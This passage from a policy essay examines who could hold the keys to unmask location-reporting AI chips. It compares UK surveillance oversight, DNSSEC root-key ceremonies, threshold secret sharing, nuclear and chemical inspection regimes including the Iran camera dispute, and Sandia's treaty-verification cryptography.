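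Refusal rates mostly measure how often applicants misjudge what a commissioner will accept. If officials could predict this exactly, they would send only acceptable applications, and the refusal rate would be zero whether the commissioner was strict or lenient. Requests for communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and from where) seem to fit this pattern. A police officer's request for phone records has usually had much less legal work than a warrant that has passed through a minister's office. IPCO's staff, not its judges, decide most of these requests. According to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026), the office authorised 316,961 of the 349,097 submitted in 2025, or about 91%. Some of the rest probably went back for correction, so the comparison with warrants is rough.

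A better test would check afterwards whether the approvals were justified. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office carried out 393 inspections in 2024, but it also approves the warrants whose use it inspects. Chips would allow a more objective check, because investigators can establish whether an unmasked chip had left its permitted area. The judges were probably asking for good evidence if 90 of 100 approved unmaskings led to diverted chips, and probably not if only five did. The panel could publish that number without naming a buyer.

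### What a judge has to take on trust

A commissioner mostly sees what the applicant chooses to provide. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* describes how this went wrong in a case about MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and its handling of an informant. IPCO found that MI5 officers had failed in their duty of candour and broken their statutory obligations to disclose information. MI5's lawyers had assumed that everyone who contributed to witness statements understood these duties, and had not explained them. On one occasion MI5 should also have checked its facts further before informing IPCO.

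Ministers can withhold information too. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary denied the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024.

An applicant for a warrant can be sincere but wrong. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reports that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, misidentified phone numbers or online accounts because one internet application worked in an unusual way. On five occasions, officers used counter-terrorism powers to stop and detain people at ports or airports and copy their devices. IPCO accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. A judge reading GCHQ's application would have been even less likely to notice it.

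Location checks on chips could fail in a similar way, for instance if a server's clock were wrong or the server were not where its operator believed. A judge deciding whether to unmask a chip would therefore need the raw measurements and an engineer to explain them. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel advises the commissioners, and in 2024 its members joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ and several police bodies.

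### Why a foreign government gains little

British judges have ruled against their own government in a surveillance case. In early 2025 Apple brought a claim over a secret order concerning its encrypted iCloud service. The order was a technical capability notice, which obliges a company to maintain the means to help with surveillance and needs a judicial commissioner's approval. The government wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, refused.

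On 19 November 2026 the tribunal went further and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Keenan and Basri (2026) point out in *The Ticker Tape* that no British court had ever before publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. They add that the tribunal will still hear crucial parts of the case in private.

According to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the tribunal held one part of the hearing in public and another with Apple present but without the campaign groups that had brought a parallel claim. It excluded both Apple and the groups from the last part, where a lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal argued in their interests. The tribunal wrote two further judgments that it cannot publish.

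A British citizen can take some comfort from this. But if Malaysian data centres were at issue, the Malaysian government would at best be in Apple's position. It could spend more than a year establishing that an order existed, and then be excluded from the hearing while the judges heard the reasons for it.

The commissioners' appointments also tie them to the British state. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Prime Minister appoints them on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor (a government minister) and the most senior judges. They serve three-year terms, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove one early, with a few exceptions such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. This protects them from dismissal, but their terms are renewable. The Prime Minister gave Sir Brian Leveson, the present head, a third term from October 2025 (IPCO's *Prime Minister reappoints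 Sir Brian Leveson as the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner* (2025)). The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, also sets the office's budget, and cut it by about 4% for 2025–26.

A single long term and a protected budget would remove those two weaknesses. American federal judges already have more security because they serve for life. But neither reform would change whose law the judge applies. In much of their work, the Act forbids commissioners to do anything they think would harm the United Kingdom's national security or economic well-being. It lifts that duty when they decide on warrants, which protects their judgement where it matters most. A foreign government would still see two officials of the same state, as with the Clipper Chip's two escrow agents.

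### Could an international court act in time?

Smugglers can move servers in a few days. International litigation often takes years, but international judges can act quickly in urgent cases. On 2 March 1999, Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, the next day. The court issued the order within about 24 hours, without a hearing, but Arizona still executed LaGrand.

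Arbitrators can routinely match that speed if everyone has agreed to the procedure in advance. At each Olympic Games, the Court of Arbitration for Sport keeps a group of arbitrators in the host city, and they normally have to decide a dispute within 24 hours. Athletes accept the court's authority when they enter the Games. An unmasking panel could work the same way, with a standing list of judges, a duty rota and one narrow question to answer.

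Holding a share would also spare the panel part of the problem that the International Court of Justice faced in the LaGrand case. The court could only order the United States to act, whereas judges with a share could themselves contribute it to the unmasking or withhold it. They still could not supply the share of a government that refused to take part.

Sharing evidence would probably cause more delay than procedure. The exporter may suspect a chip because of an intercepted call or an informant, and may be unwilling to reveal either to a judge from another country. Requests that depend only on the chip's signed report and the timing of its reply could go to an international panel within a day. For other requests, the exporter would have to reveal its source or drop the request.

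### The guardians of the root key

When someone visits a website, the domain name system (DNS) gives their computer the address to contact. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that forged answers can be detected. Each signing key is certified by a key one level up, and the chain ends at the root key-signing key. ICANN, a California non-profit that coordinates internet names, operates this key through its affiliate PTI. The American company Verisign maintains the root zone, the list at the top of the system.

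ICANN keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by one of the volunteers, explains that the devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. Each site has a spare device, and either site can take over from the other, according to a speaker at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021).

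About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites for a ceremony where they use the root key to sign the working keys for the coming months. Each site has seven volunteers called cryptographic officers. Each officer who attends brings a key that opens a safe-deposit box in the building, which holds a credential for the device (IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*). IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires at least three of the seven officers to take part before staff can activate a device. Officers also watch the procedure and report publicly on whether it was done properly.

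ICANN keeps encrypted backups of the root key, and seven more volunteers each hold a share of the key that decrypts those backups. If ICANN lost the devices at both sites, any five of the seven could restore the root key on new equipment.

| Group | Rule | Absences that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Officers at each site | 3-of-7 | 5 |
| Recovery share holders | 5-of-7 | 3 |

This makes signing hard to obstruct and recovery hard to abuse, which is sensible because signing is frequent and recovery should almost never happen.

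The 21 volunteers come from 17 countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. One officer in Virginia and two recovery share holders are American. Jiankang Yao, from China, has held a recovery share since 2010, through years of trade disputes and export controls. Even if the Chinese government could command his share, one share of seven would not be enough to restore the key or prevent its recovery.

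The officers' spread of nationalities protects the key less than it appears to, because the officers control access to credentials stored in ICANN's two buildings, both in the United States. The US government could seize the devices and drill open the boxes. The officers and the rest of the world would find out, but the officers could not prevent it.

The pandemic showed how much control the operator has. In April 2020, officers who could not travel to the ceremony sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff and followed by video while a small team in California carried it out. The team signed nine months' worth of material instead of the usual three, so that the next ceremony could be postponed. The internet kept working, but one organisation's employees held everything needed to use the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) now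 contains separate plans for missing officers, unavailable sites, a stolen key and a lost one.

An unmasking scheme could give its holders more control than this. A 2008 US government paper, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, proposed that several organisations each hold a share of the root key itself. Ghadafi's signature scheme works more like that proposal. The holders can keep their shares and compute their partial results in their own countries, so travel restrictions would not stop them and no single building would hold all the shares.

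However, they would no longer be able to watch each other in one room, and secrecy is more dangerous for unmasking than for signing. Someone who misuses the root key has to send a forged signature to a victim, who may keep it as evidence, whereas holders who misuse an unmasking key learn an identity without leaving any trace for the owner to find.

### When one trustee loses a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research needed all three trustees' keys to decrypt the result of its 2025 election, so it voided the election when one trustee lost a key. For the rerun, it required only two of the three keys, replaced the trustee who had lost the key, and promised written instructions to all three trustees.

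To see what the association gained and gave up, suppose that each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a share and a 5% chance of misusing it, and that these events are independent.

| Rule | Chance that too few shares remain | Chance that enough trustees misuse theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |

With three trustees, the association could only reduce one risk by increasing the other. Seven trustees under a 5-of-7 rule would have reduced both risks compared with the original arrangement. Losing an unmasking key would also do more lasting damage than losing an election key. The association could ask its members to vote again. A chip scheme could issue a new key for future reports, but no one could ever unmask the old ones, including those from chips that smugglers had already moved.

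The calculation assumes independence, which a government can destroy by compelling several trustees at once.

### Orders a trustee cannot refuse

A state can order its own trustee to use a share or forbid the trustee to use it. To protect against both orders, no government should be able to compel enough trustees to unmask a chip or to block an unmasking. Under a 4-of-7 rule, either takes four trustees, so up to three can come from one country. Close allies may need to be counted as one country. Where trustees live and keep their shares matters as well as their citizenship, since police can detain a Swiss professor at an airport in Virginia or Shanghai.

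Such orders may be secret. An academic who guards a share in addition to a day job lacks the money Apple had to fight one in court for well over a year. CSET's third party, which would need the Commerce Department's certification, would be even less able to resist. States that join a scheme could pass laws that shield trustees from orders about their shares, though a foreign government would have to trust those laws to hold in a crisis. Even if the laws failed, it would help to keep each share in a tamper-resistant device that works only on requests already entered in a log that all the holders can read. A government could still force its trustee to act, but the other holders would know.

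### Choosing and replacing trustees

IANA asks for statements of interest from the internet community and excludes anyone directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. For chips, the equivalent rule would exclude people who work for chipmakers, cloud companies or the governments involved. That might leave few candidates, because many people who understand AI chips well have worked for one of them. The operator's role in choosing trustees would also be harder to accept, because a host state has little reason to trust seven independent experts if the exporter picked them all. Each government could propose candidates and reject some of the other's.

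Trustees also retire, fall ill and die. Fourteen of the 21 root-key volunteers have joined since 2022, and IANA keeps 12 more in reserve. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who held a recovery share, died in 2021, and a successor took over the following year. Recovery was still possible during the vacancy because it needed only five of the seven shares. British law lets the Investigatory Powers Commissioner cover a shortage of judges by appointing temporary commissioners for up to six months at a time.

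A departing trustee could keep a copy of their mathematical share, so the remaining holders need to change the shares when they replace someone. In Shamir's scheme, each share is a point on a curve, and the key is the curve's value at zero. The holders can jointly add a second, random curve whose value at zero is zero, which changes every share but leaves the key the same. They give the successor the new share that replaces the departing trustee's, and nobody has to reassemble the key. An old share no longer combines with new ones, but enough old shares from the same period would still reveal the key, so the remaining holders must destroy theirs after each change.

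### Knowing what one is approving

Volunteers at a root-key ceremony need little judgement because they follow a published script and nothing unexpected should happen. Unmasking requests would differ from case to case, so trustees would need to judge each one. A trustee who approved requests just because the paperwork looked complete would add no protection.

Trustees could decide some requests well with modest training. Suppose the rules allow unmasking when a chip licensed for Malaysia answers a server in Hong Kong within 10 milliseconds, which means the chip is closer to Hong Kong than any part of Malaysia is. A trustee can check the signature, the timing and the arithmetic without seeing any intelligence. The remaining doubt is whether the server was in Hong Kong, which a second server run by a different operator could help settle.

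Other requests would call for a judge's skills. If an informant says a sanctioned company is renting a chip that has never left Malaysia, the exporting state might want to unmask it. Whoever decides has to weigh the informant's reliability against the owner's privacy, and probably needs a security clearance to hear the evidence. The exporting state would grant that clearance only to people it trusts, and the host state is unlikely to choose the same people.

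## Nuclear and chemical inspections: an international agency as holder

If an exporting state and a host state can't agree on a judge or a trustee, they might both accept an international agency, whose staff come from many countries. Two agencies have long inspected sites that governments would rather keep private. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague does similar work for chemicals. Both have skilled inspectors, but their access to a suspicious site depends on who can start an inspection and who can stop it. An agency that held a share of the power to unmask chips would need similar rules for who decides when its staff use that share.

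### Who can start an inspection, and who can stop it

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The requesting state writes to the OPCW's director-general, who starts preparing at once, and to its Executive Council of 41 member states. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all the Council's members vote to stop it because they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope.

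Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, three quarters of the Council's 41 members rounded up. The requesting and inspected states do not vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and any nine of them can ensure the inspection goes ahead by declining to object. The inspected state can still shield equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention's annex also gives it up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before it must let them into the site.

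No state is known to have demanded a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so nobody knows whether the 12-hour rule would work under pressure. Governments have preferred quieter methods, such as the fact-finding missions that the OPCW sent to Syria from 2014 with Syria's consent. If a challenge inspection finds nothing, the state that demanded it is embarrassed and may face a demand in return.

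The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) has the opposite default. Any member can request an inspection to find out whether a nuclear explosion has taken place, but it goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council approve it within 96 hours. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The requesting state and the suspected state can join the discussion but not vote, so if both sit on the Council, 20 of the other 49 members can block the inspection by abstaining. North America and Western Europe have ten seats and would need 20 votes from other regions to approve an inspection.

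Once the Council approves an inspection, stopping it is harder than letting it continue. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and report on progress within 25 days of the approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members, at least 26, votes to stop it.

Nobody has used this procedure either, because the treaty has never entered into force. It requires 44 named states to ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its monitoring stations already work, however, and detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. A chip scheme could end up in a similar position, with servers collecting anonymous reports while governments argue over who may act on them.

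In the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Only the IAEA could start the process for gaining access to an undeclared site. If it suspected secret nuclear work there, it first had to explain its concern to Iran and ask for clarification. It could then request access, giving its reasons in writing. If the two sides had not settled the matter within 14 days of that request, the dispute went to a Joint Commission of the deal's eight participants: Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union.

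The Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it, bringing the total to 24 days. This period began only with the request for access, and the deal set no deadline for the questions and answers that came before it.

EEAS's *Annex IV*, the part of the deal that governed the Commission, gave each participant one vote and required either consensus or five votes in favour. Iran could therefore vote on its own case. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the agency had no vote because it was not a party to the deal.

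There is no public record of the Commission voting on access, though its work was confidential and a vote could have remained secret. The best-known dispute did not go through the Commission. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared places under its other agreements with Iran. Iran refused until August, about seven months later, when the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, negotiated access in Tehran.

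| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask for an inspection | Any member state | Any member state | The IAEA |
| If nobody votes | It goes ahead | It does not happen | Iran can keep the site closed |
| Votes that decide | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it | 5 of 8 to settle a dispute |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 96 hours | 24 days |
| Does the inspected state vote? | No | No | Yes |
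| Known use | None | None; not in force | None |

Suppose an agency holds a share required to unmask a chip, and a member state reports that the chip has answered from the wrong country. Under the chemical rule, the agency would supply its share after 12 hours unless 31 governments objected. Under the test-ban rule, it would have to wait up to four days for 30 governments to agree. Under the Iran rule, the wait could last up to 24 days. Since smugglers can move servers in a few days, only the chemical rule is clearly fast enough.

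But the chemical rule may be too permissive for chips. A challenge inspection is expensive and public, which discourages casual requests. Unmasking a report takes little computing, so a state could submit thousands of requests and rebuild the inventory that anonymity was meant to hide. A chip treaty that copied the rule would need to limit the number of requests each state can make per year. It could also borrow penalties from the test-ban treaty, whose Council can charge a state for the preparations that an abusive request caused and suspend its right to make further requests.

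Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, the Executive Council can stop an inspection partway through. Unmasking a chip can't be undone, so governments would have to raise any objections beforehand.

The test-ban treaty also requires an inspection request to rest on data from the monitoring stations or on technical information a state has gathered lawfully by its own means, so an informant's tip is not enough. A chip's signed report and the timing of its reply would easily meet such a standard, but intelligence about who was renting the chip would not.

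### How one departure changed the Iran vote

In 2015 the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had exactly the five Commission votes needed to settle a dispute over access. *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, by NIAC, an advocacy group that supported the deal, described this as a 5–3 majority for binding decisions, although the deal's text says only that the Commission would "advise" and Iran would then comply. Iran, Russia and China had three votes, one short of the four needed to block a decision. But if Germany had abstained, the other four could not have opened a site without a vote from Russia, China or Iran itself.

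The United States left the deal in May 2018. The other participants kept the Joint Commission going, and it issued a statement that July (EEAS, 2018). The deal set the threshold at five participants, and there is no public sign that anyone changed it.

| | Participants | Votes needed | Western votes | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the US withdrawal | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| After the US withdrawal | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

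After the American withdrawal, Iran, Russia and China could together block any decision on access, without having negotiated for that power. The drafters could have prevented this by requiring a majority of the participants instead of five votes. The threshold would still have been five of eight in 2015, but it would have fallen to four of seven after the withdrawal, so the Europeans could still have outvoted the other three.

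The five Western votes were never fully independent either. The EU's foreign-policy chief, who cast its vote, answers to the member states, including France, Germany and, until 2020, Britain. Iran had reason to see the five votes as two blocs, one American and one European, and the five-vote majority ended when the United States left.

A state that leaves an agreement can lose its vote but keep its share of a cryptographic key. If the eight participants had each held a share under a 5-of-8 rule, the United States would still have had its share on a computer at home after it left in 2018. It could have combined that share with the four European ones to unmask chips while no longer honouring any of its own promises.

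The remaining holders could guard against this by replacing all the shares and giving none to the United States, as trustees would after a colleague leaves. They would then face the same problem as in the Iran deal, because the Europeans would hold four of the seven shares and need five. Lowering the threshold to four would take at least five of the old shares, so without American help the Europeans would need Iran, Russia or China to help remove the veto those three had just gained. A treaty would therefore have to settle in advance what happens to the shares and the threshold when a member leaves.

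### The recordings Iran kept

The closest precedent for a host state withholding its share involves surveillance video from Iran. Under the 2015 deal, the IAEA had cameras and meters in places its ordinary inspections do not cover, such as the workshops where Iran makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors used them to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record showing that nobody had made or moved anything unseen.

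In December 2020 Iran's parliament ordered the government to restrict this extra monitoring. The Express Tribune's *Iran starts limiting UN inspections until US lifts sanctions* describes the restrictions as the latest of several retaliations for the American withdrawal. On 21 February 2021, two days before they took effect, Iran and the agency announced a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" in a joint statement (IAEA, 2021). The cameras would stay on, but Iran would keep the recordings.

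According to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, Iran would give the agency the recordings if it got relief from sanctions, but would erase them if the sanctions were not fully lifted within three months. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali-Akbar Salehi, repeated the threat on television, according to IRNA's *Iran to Disable IAEA Cameras If Sanctions Not Lifted in 3 Months* (2021).

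The three months passed without a settlement. The two sides extended the understanding to 24 June, after which it lapsed, according to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council. Iran's foreign ministry said the government had decided internally not to delete the data (World Nuclear News' *Iran-IAEA cooperation unclear as 'technical understanding' expires*). In September 2021 Grossi negotiated permission to service the cameras, which he said would "allow time for diplomacy" (Arms Control Association's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure*). The memory cards stayed in Iran. Iran's envoy said the agency would not get them until Iran resumed implementing the deal, according to Crisis Group.

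The agency put its own seals on the stored recordings. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, so inspectors could have detected tampering the next time Iran let them look, but they could not watch any of the footage.

Some of the footage disappeared anyway after an apparent act of sabotage, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021. Iran removed the four cameras there and did not let inspectors examine them until September. One had been destroyed, and its storage medium was missing from the wreckage, according to an IAEA report seen by Bloomberg (2021). Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that Grossi doubted the missing unit had simply vanished. The agency could not settle the question, and an unmasking panel would likewise be unable to establish whether a government had really lost its share. Inspectors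 installed new cameras at Karaj in December, after a gap of about six months.

The arrangement ended in June 2022. On 8 June, the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors adopted a resolution pressing Iran to help resolve long-standing questions about its nuclear work (IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022)). The vote was 30 to 2, with three abstentions (Iran Times' *Text of IAEA resolution on Iran* (2022)). The same day, Iran asked the agency to take out its extra equipment. Over the next few days, inspectors removed 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems and stored them at the sites, again under seal.

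IAEA's report of 9 June, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), said the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras were running again within three to four weeks. IAEA's September report of the same title noted that more than 12 weeks had passed. Even if Iran handed over every recording and related document, and all of them were accurate, the agency would have considerable difficulty confirming how many centrifuges Iran had. IAEA (2025) stated that the lost continuity could not be restored.

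There is no public sign that Iran ever released or erased the recordings. Some may have been destroyed in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed sites at Natanz and Isfahan, where the agency had stored equipment. Iran's condition for releasing them lapsed with the 2015 deal.

The inspectors could not give Iran what it demanded, because only governments, chiefly the American one, could lift the sanctions. A host state that held a required share could likewise refuse to unmask a smuggled chip until Washington licensed more exports or dropped an unrelated tariff, and the agency could grant neither.

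The recordings became less useful the longer Iran held them. While the cameras were running, the footage could have completed an unbroken record, but after the gap it covered only a past period. A host's share would probably lose value similarly. It could help investigators find a smuggled server if the host supplied it within a day, but a year later it might only help them learn who had bought the server.

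A chip scheme would have two advantages over the cameras. Iran held the only copies of the recordings, whereas a server abroad would store each anonymous report as it arrived. A host could refuse to use its share but could not destroy the report, so the holders could still unmask it if the host relented. Each chip also has its own identity, so inspectors returning after a gap could have every chip produce a signature and check the signatures against the factory's records. That is easier than working out how many unmarked centrifuge parts a workshop has made.

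A host could still order data centres to block the reports, cutting off the monitoring as Iran did in June 2022. Inspectors could later count the chips but might never learn what those chips had computed in the meantime. If a treaty banned large training runs, a gap of a few months could be long enough to finish one.

### The agency's access to Iran in late 2026

The IAEA now sees much less than it did when Iran was withholding the recordings. It withdrew all its inspectors for safety by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, according to IAEA (2025). Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

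The agency's greatest concern is Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives the last known figure as 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. That is enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not verified it for about 17 months. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about just before the 2025 strikes.

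Satellite images fill little of the gap. Newsday reported in February 2026 that they showed regular traffic near a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched material. The agency could also see activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not tell what it was for.

Iran says it will resume full cooperation when conditions permit, but not while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. Its ambassador told the Board that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV. The United States and the three main European powers call this stonewalling and cite Grossi's repeated statement that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors from returning.

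Iran has reason to fear attack. On 12 June 2025 the Board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Israel had been planning the operation for much longer, so the vote probably did not cause it. But a host state could reasonably worry that a report giving the exact location of its most valuable equipment might help an attacker choose targets. The same worry would apply to large data centres, which are harder to hide than uranium and might matter as much in a war over AI.

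### Mandate, staff and secrecy

Even this damaged relationship shows some strengths of an agency. The IAEA's basic right to inspect comes from a permanent agreement with Iran that predates the 2015 deal and outlived it. When Iran cut back the extra monitoring in 2021, it promised to keep applying that agreement in full. Inspectors were at Bushehr as recently as September 2026, even though two of the agency's most powerful members had gone to war with Iran that year. An unmasking power would probably last longer as part of a permanent agreement like this one than as an extra that the host could withdraw.

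The agency also has experienced staff, who can do more inspection work than any panel of volunteer trustees could. Before the 2025 strikes, it carried out hundreds of inspections a year in Iran, taking more than 1,000 person-days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

Treaty rules are meant to protect international inspectors and their colleagues from pressure by their own governments. The test-ban treaty forbids its director-general, inspectors and other staff from seeking or accepting instructions from any government, and the IAEA's statute contains a similar rule. Host countries don't rely entirely on these rules. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to accept inspectors from countries it had diplomatic relations with, which excluded Americans. In 2023 it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

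Holding a share would make the agency less dependent on the host. Its staff could use the share in Vienna without a visa or an escort, and the host could not reject the person doing the work. They would need the host's permission only afterwards, to visit the building where the chip was. Existing proposals for an AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA rely much more on visits.

The agencies also have rules to protect secrets. The IAEA's statute forbids staff from disclosing industrial secrets they learn through their work. The test-ban treaty gives the inspected state 48 hours to comment on a draft inspection report and to mark information that is unrelated to the inspection and should stay inside the secretariat. An inspected state can also respond in its own words. In June 2025, the IAEA sent all its member states Iran's explanatory note on a critical report (IAEA's *Communication from the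 Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)).

These rules work less well once the agency shares information with member states. The Associated Press saw the IAEA's confidential report on Iran on 13 November 2026, the day the agency circulated it to member states. Bloomberg obtained the 16-page report on the Karaj cameras in 2021. Any of the governments that received these reports could have leaked them, so the press stories don't prove that inspectors are careless.

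In a letter to the agency that month, Iran complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the Iranian nuclear programme. It insisted that nobody should disclose, misuse or exploit what inspectors learn. Governments have misused inspections before. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

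An agency that helped unmask chips could limit leaks by giving a chip's identity only to the state that asked and the state where the chip was. It would tell its other members only that a chip had been unmasked. This would also make it easier to work out who had leaked an identity.

### Pressure from members

An agency's staff may be independent, but governments make up its governing board. In April 2002 the United States, then the OPCW's largest contributor, persuaded members to remove the director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back.

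Members can also influence an agency through its funding. In 2022 the monitoring connected with the Iran deal cost the IAEA €9.8 million, and €4.3 million of that (44%) came from voluntary contributions. A few donors could have ended much of the work without a vote by not renewing their contributions. Unmasking should cost far less, since most of the money would go on the servers that collect the reports. But the agency would still need enough secure income to run its own equipment and check other people's.

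The Board's decisions can also lead inspectors to lose access. In June 2022, Iran ordered the cameras out on the day the Board voted to criticize it. On 20 November 2025, the Board adopted another resolution on Iran, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) cites as the basis for its reporting. Iran responded by cancelling an arrangement for resuming inspections that it had made with Grossi in Cairo two months earlier.

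An agency's share is therefore not automatically neutral. If the board decides by majority when to use it, the share effectively belongs to whichever group of states can win the vote. China and Russia were the two dissenters in the 30 to 2 vote of June 2022, so a Chinese official could fairly ask how often Beijing would win. Letting the director-general decide according to published technical criteria would make use of the share depend less on votes, though the Bustani case shows that members can still remove the director-general.

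The IAEA also cannot punish a state that ignores it. It can report a breach to its Board, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The 2015 deal kept a Russian or Chinese veto from protecting Iran. If a participant formally complained that Iran had broken the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

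The United States tried to use this procedure in 2020, but almost all the Council's members refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned that September, but Iran still did not open the bombed sites.

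## Key-sharing designs for treaties between rivals

Rivals that won't trust an agency's governing board can divide the keys among themselves. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began designing such a system in the early 1970s for a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Their system protected seismic readings, but researchers have since proposed dividing power over AI chips in similar ways.

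### Seismic readings that both sides could trust

The United States wanted to put seismic sensors in boreholes on Soviet soil to check that the Soviet Union was keeping a test ban. *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, by Gustavus Simmons, who headed Sandia's cryptographic work, explains what each side needed. The Soviet Union had to be able to read everything the stations sent, since the United States might otherwise use them to transmit other intelligence. The United States had to be sure that the Soviets had not altered the readings to hide an explosion. Neither encrypting the readings nor sending them unprotected would have met both needs, because the Soviets could not have read encrypted readings and could have altered unprotected ones.

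In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its readings in plain form, followed by a short encrypted code computed from the whole message. The Soviets could understand the readings immediately but not the code, which might have hidden a message. The Americans would later give them the key so they could check the code, while the station moved on to a new key. Both sides relied on the same cipher, since the Soviets would have had to break it to forge a reading, and the Americans to hide a message in a code that still passed the check. If the station used a new key for each short block of data, the Soviets would wait little longer than a satellite signal's round trip to check each block.

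Public-key cryptography, published a few years later, removed the wait. The station could sign its readings with a secret key, which it would erase if anyone tampered with the station, and the Americans could give the Soviets the matching public key. The Soviets could then check each message before it left the country but could not forge one. A host state could check its chips' reports in the same way, holding each report briefly at the data centre before releasing it.

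### Proof for a third party

The Americans still could not prove a violation to anyone else. They knew the secret key, so the Soviets could dismiss an incriminating message as an American forgery. This would matter if the United States had to persuade the United Nations, but not if it meant to respond alone, as it did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric testing after the Soviets had broken a moratorium.

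Sandia considered mixing contributions from every party into one key. The mathematics worked, but each party would have had to trust the equipment that used the key. Sandia instead settled on a chain of devices. The host, the monitoring state and one or more arbiters would each build one, with a secret key that only its builder knew. The readings would pass through all the devices, and each would add its own cryptographic protection. Everyone would have the public keys and could read and check the result, but forging it would take all the secret keys.

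This protects each party differently. The United States could not fabricate a violation without the other parties' keys, so an arbiter could believe its evidence. The Soviet Union could not disown a message by publishing its own key and claiming that anybody might have used it, because the other keys would still be secret. If the Soviet Union and the arbiter conspired, they could not deceive the United States, which would still recognise genuine messages by its own device, though it could not convince outsiders. Simmons's later paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, presents the chain as a complete technical solution, reached after nearly two decades of work.

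With three parties, the chain resembles a 3-of-3 rule, which would normally let any one of them block a reading. But the devices sign automatically, so no official can refuse to sign an awkward reading. The host could cut the cable, but everyone would notice that the station had stopped transmitting.

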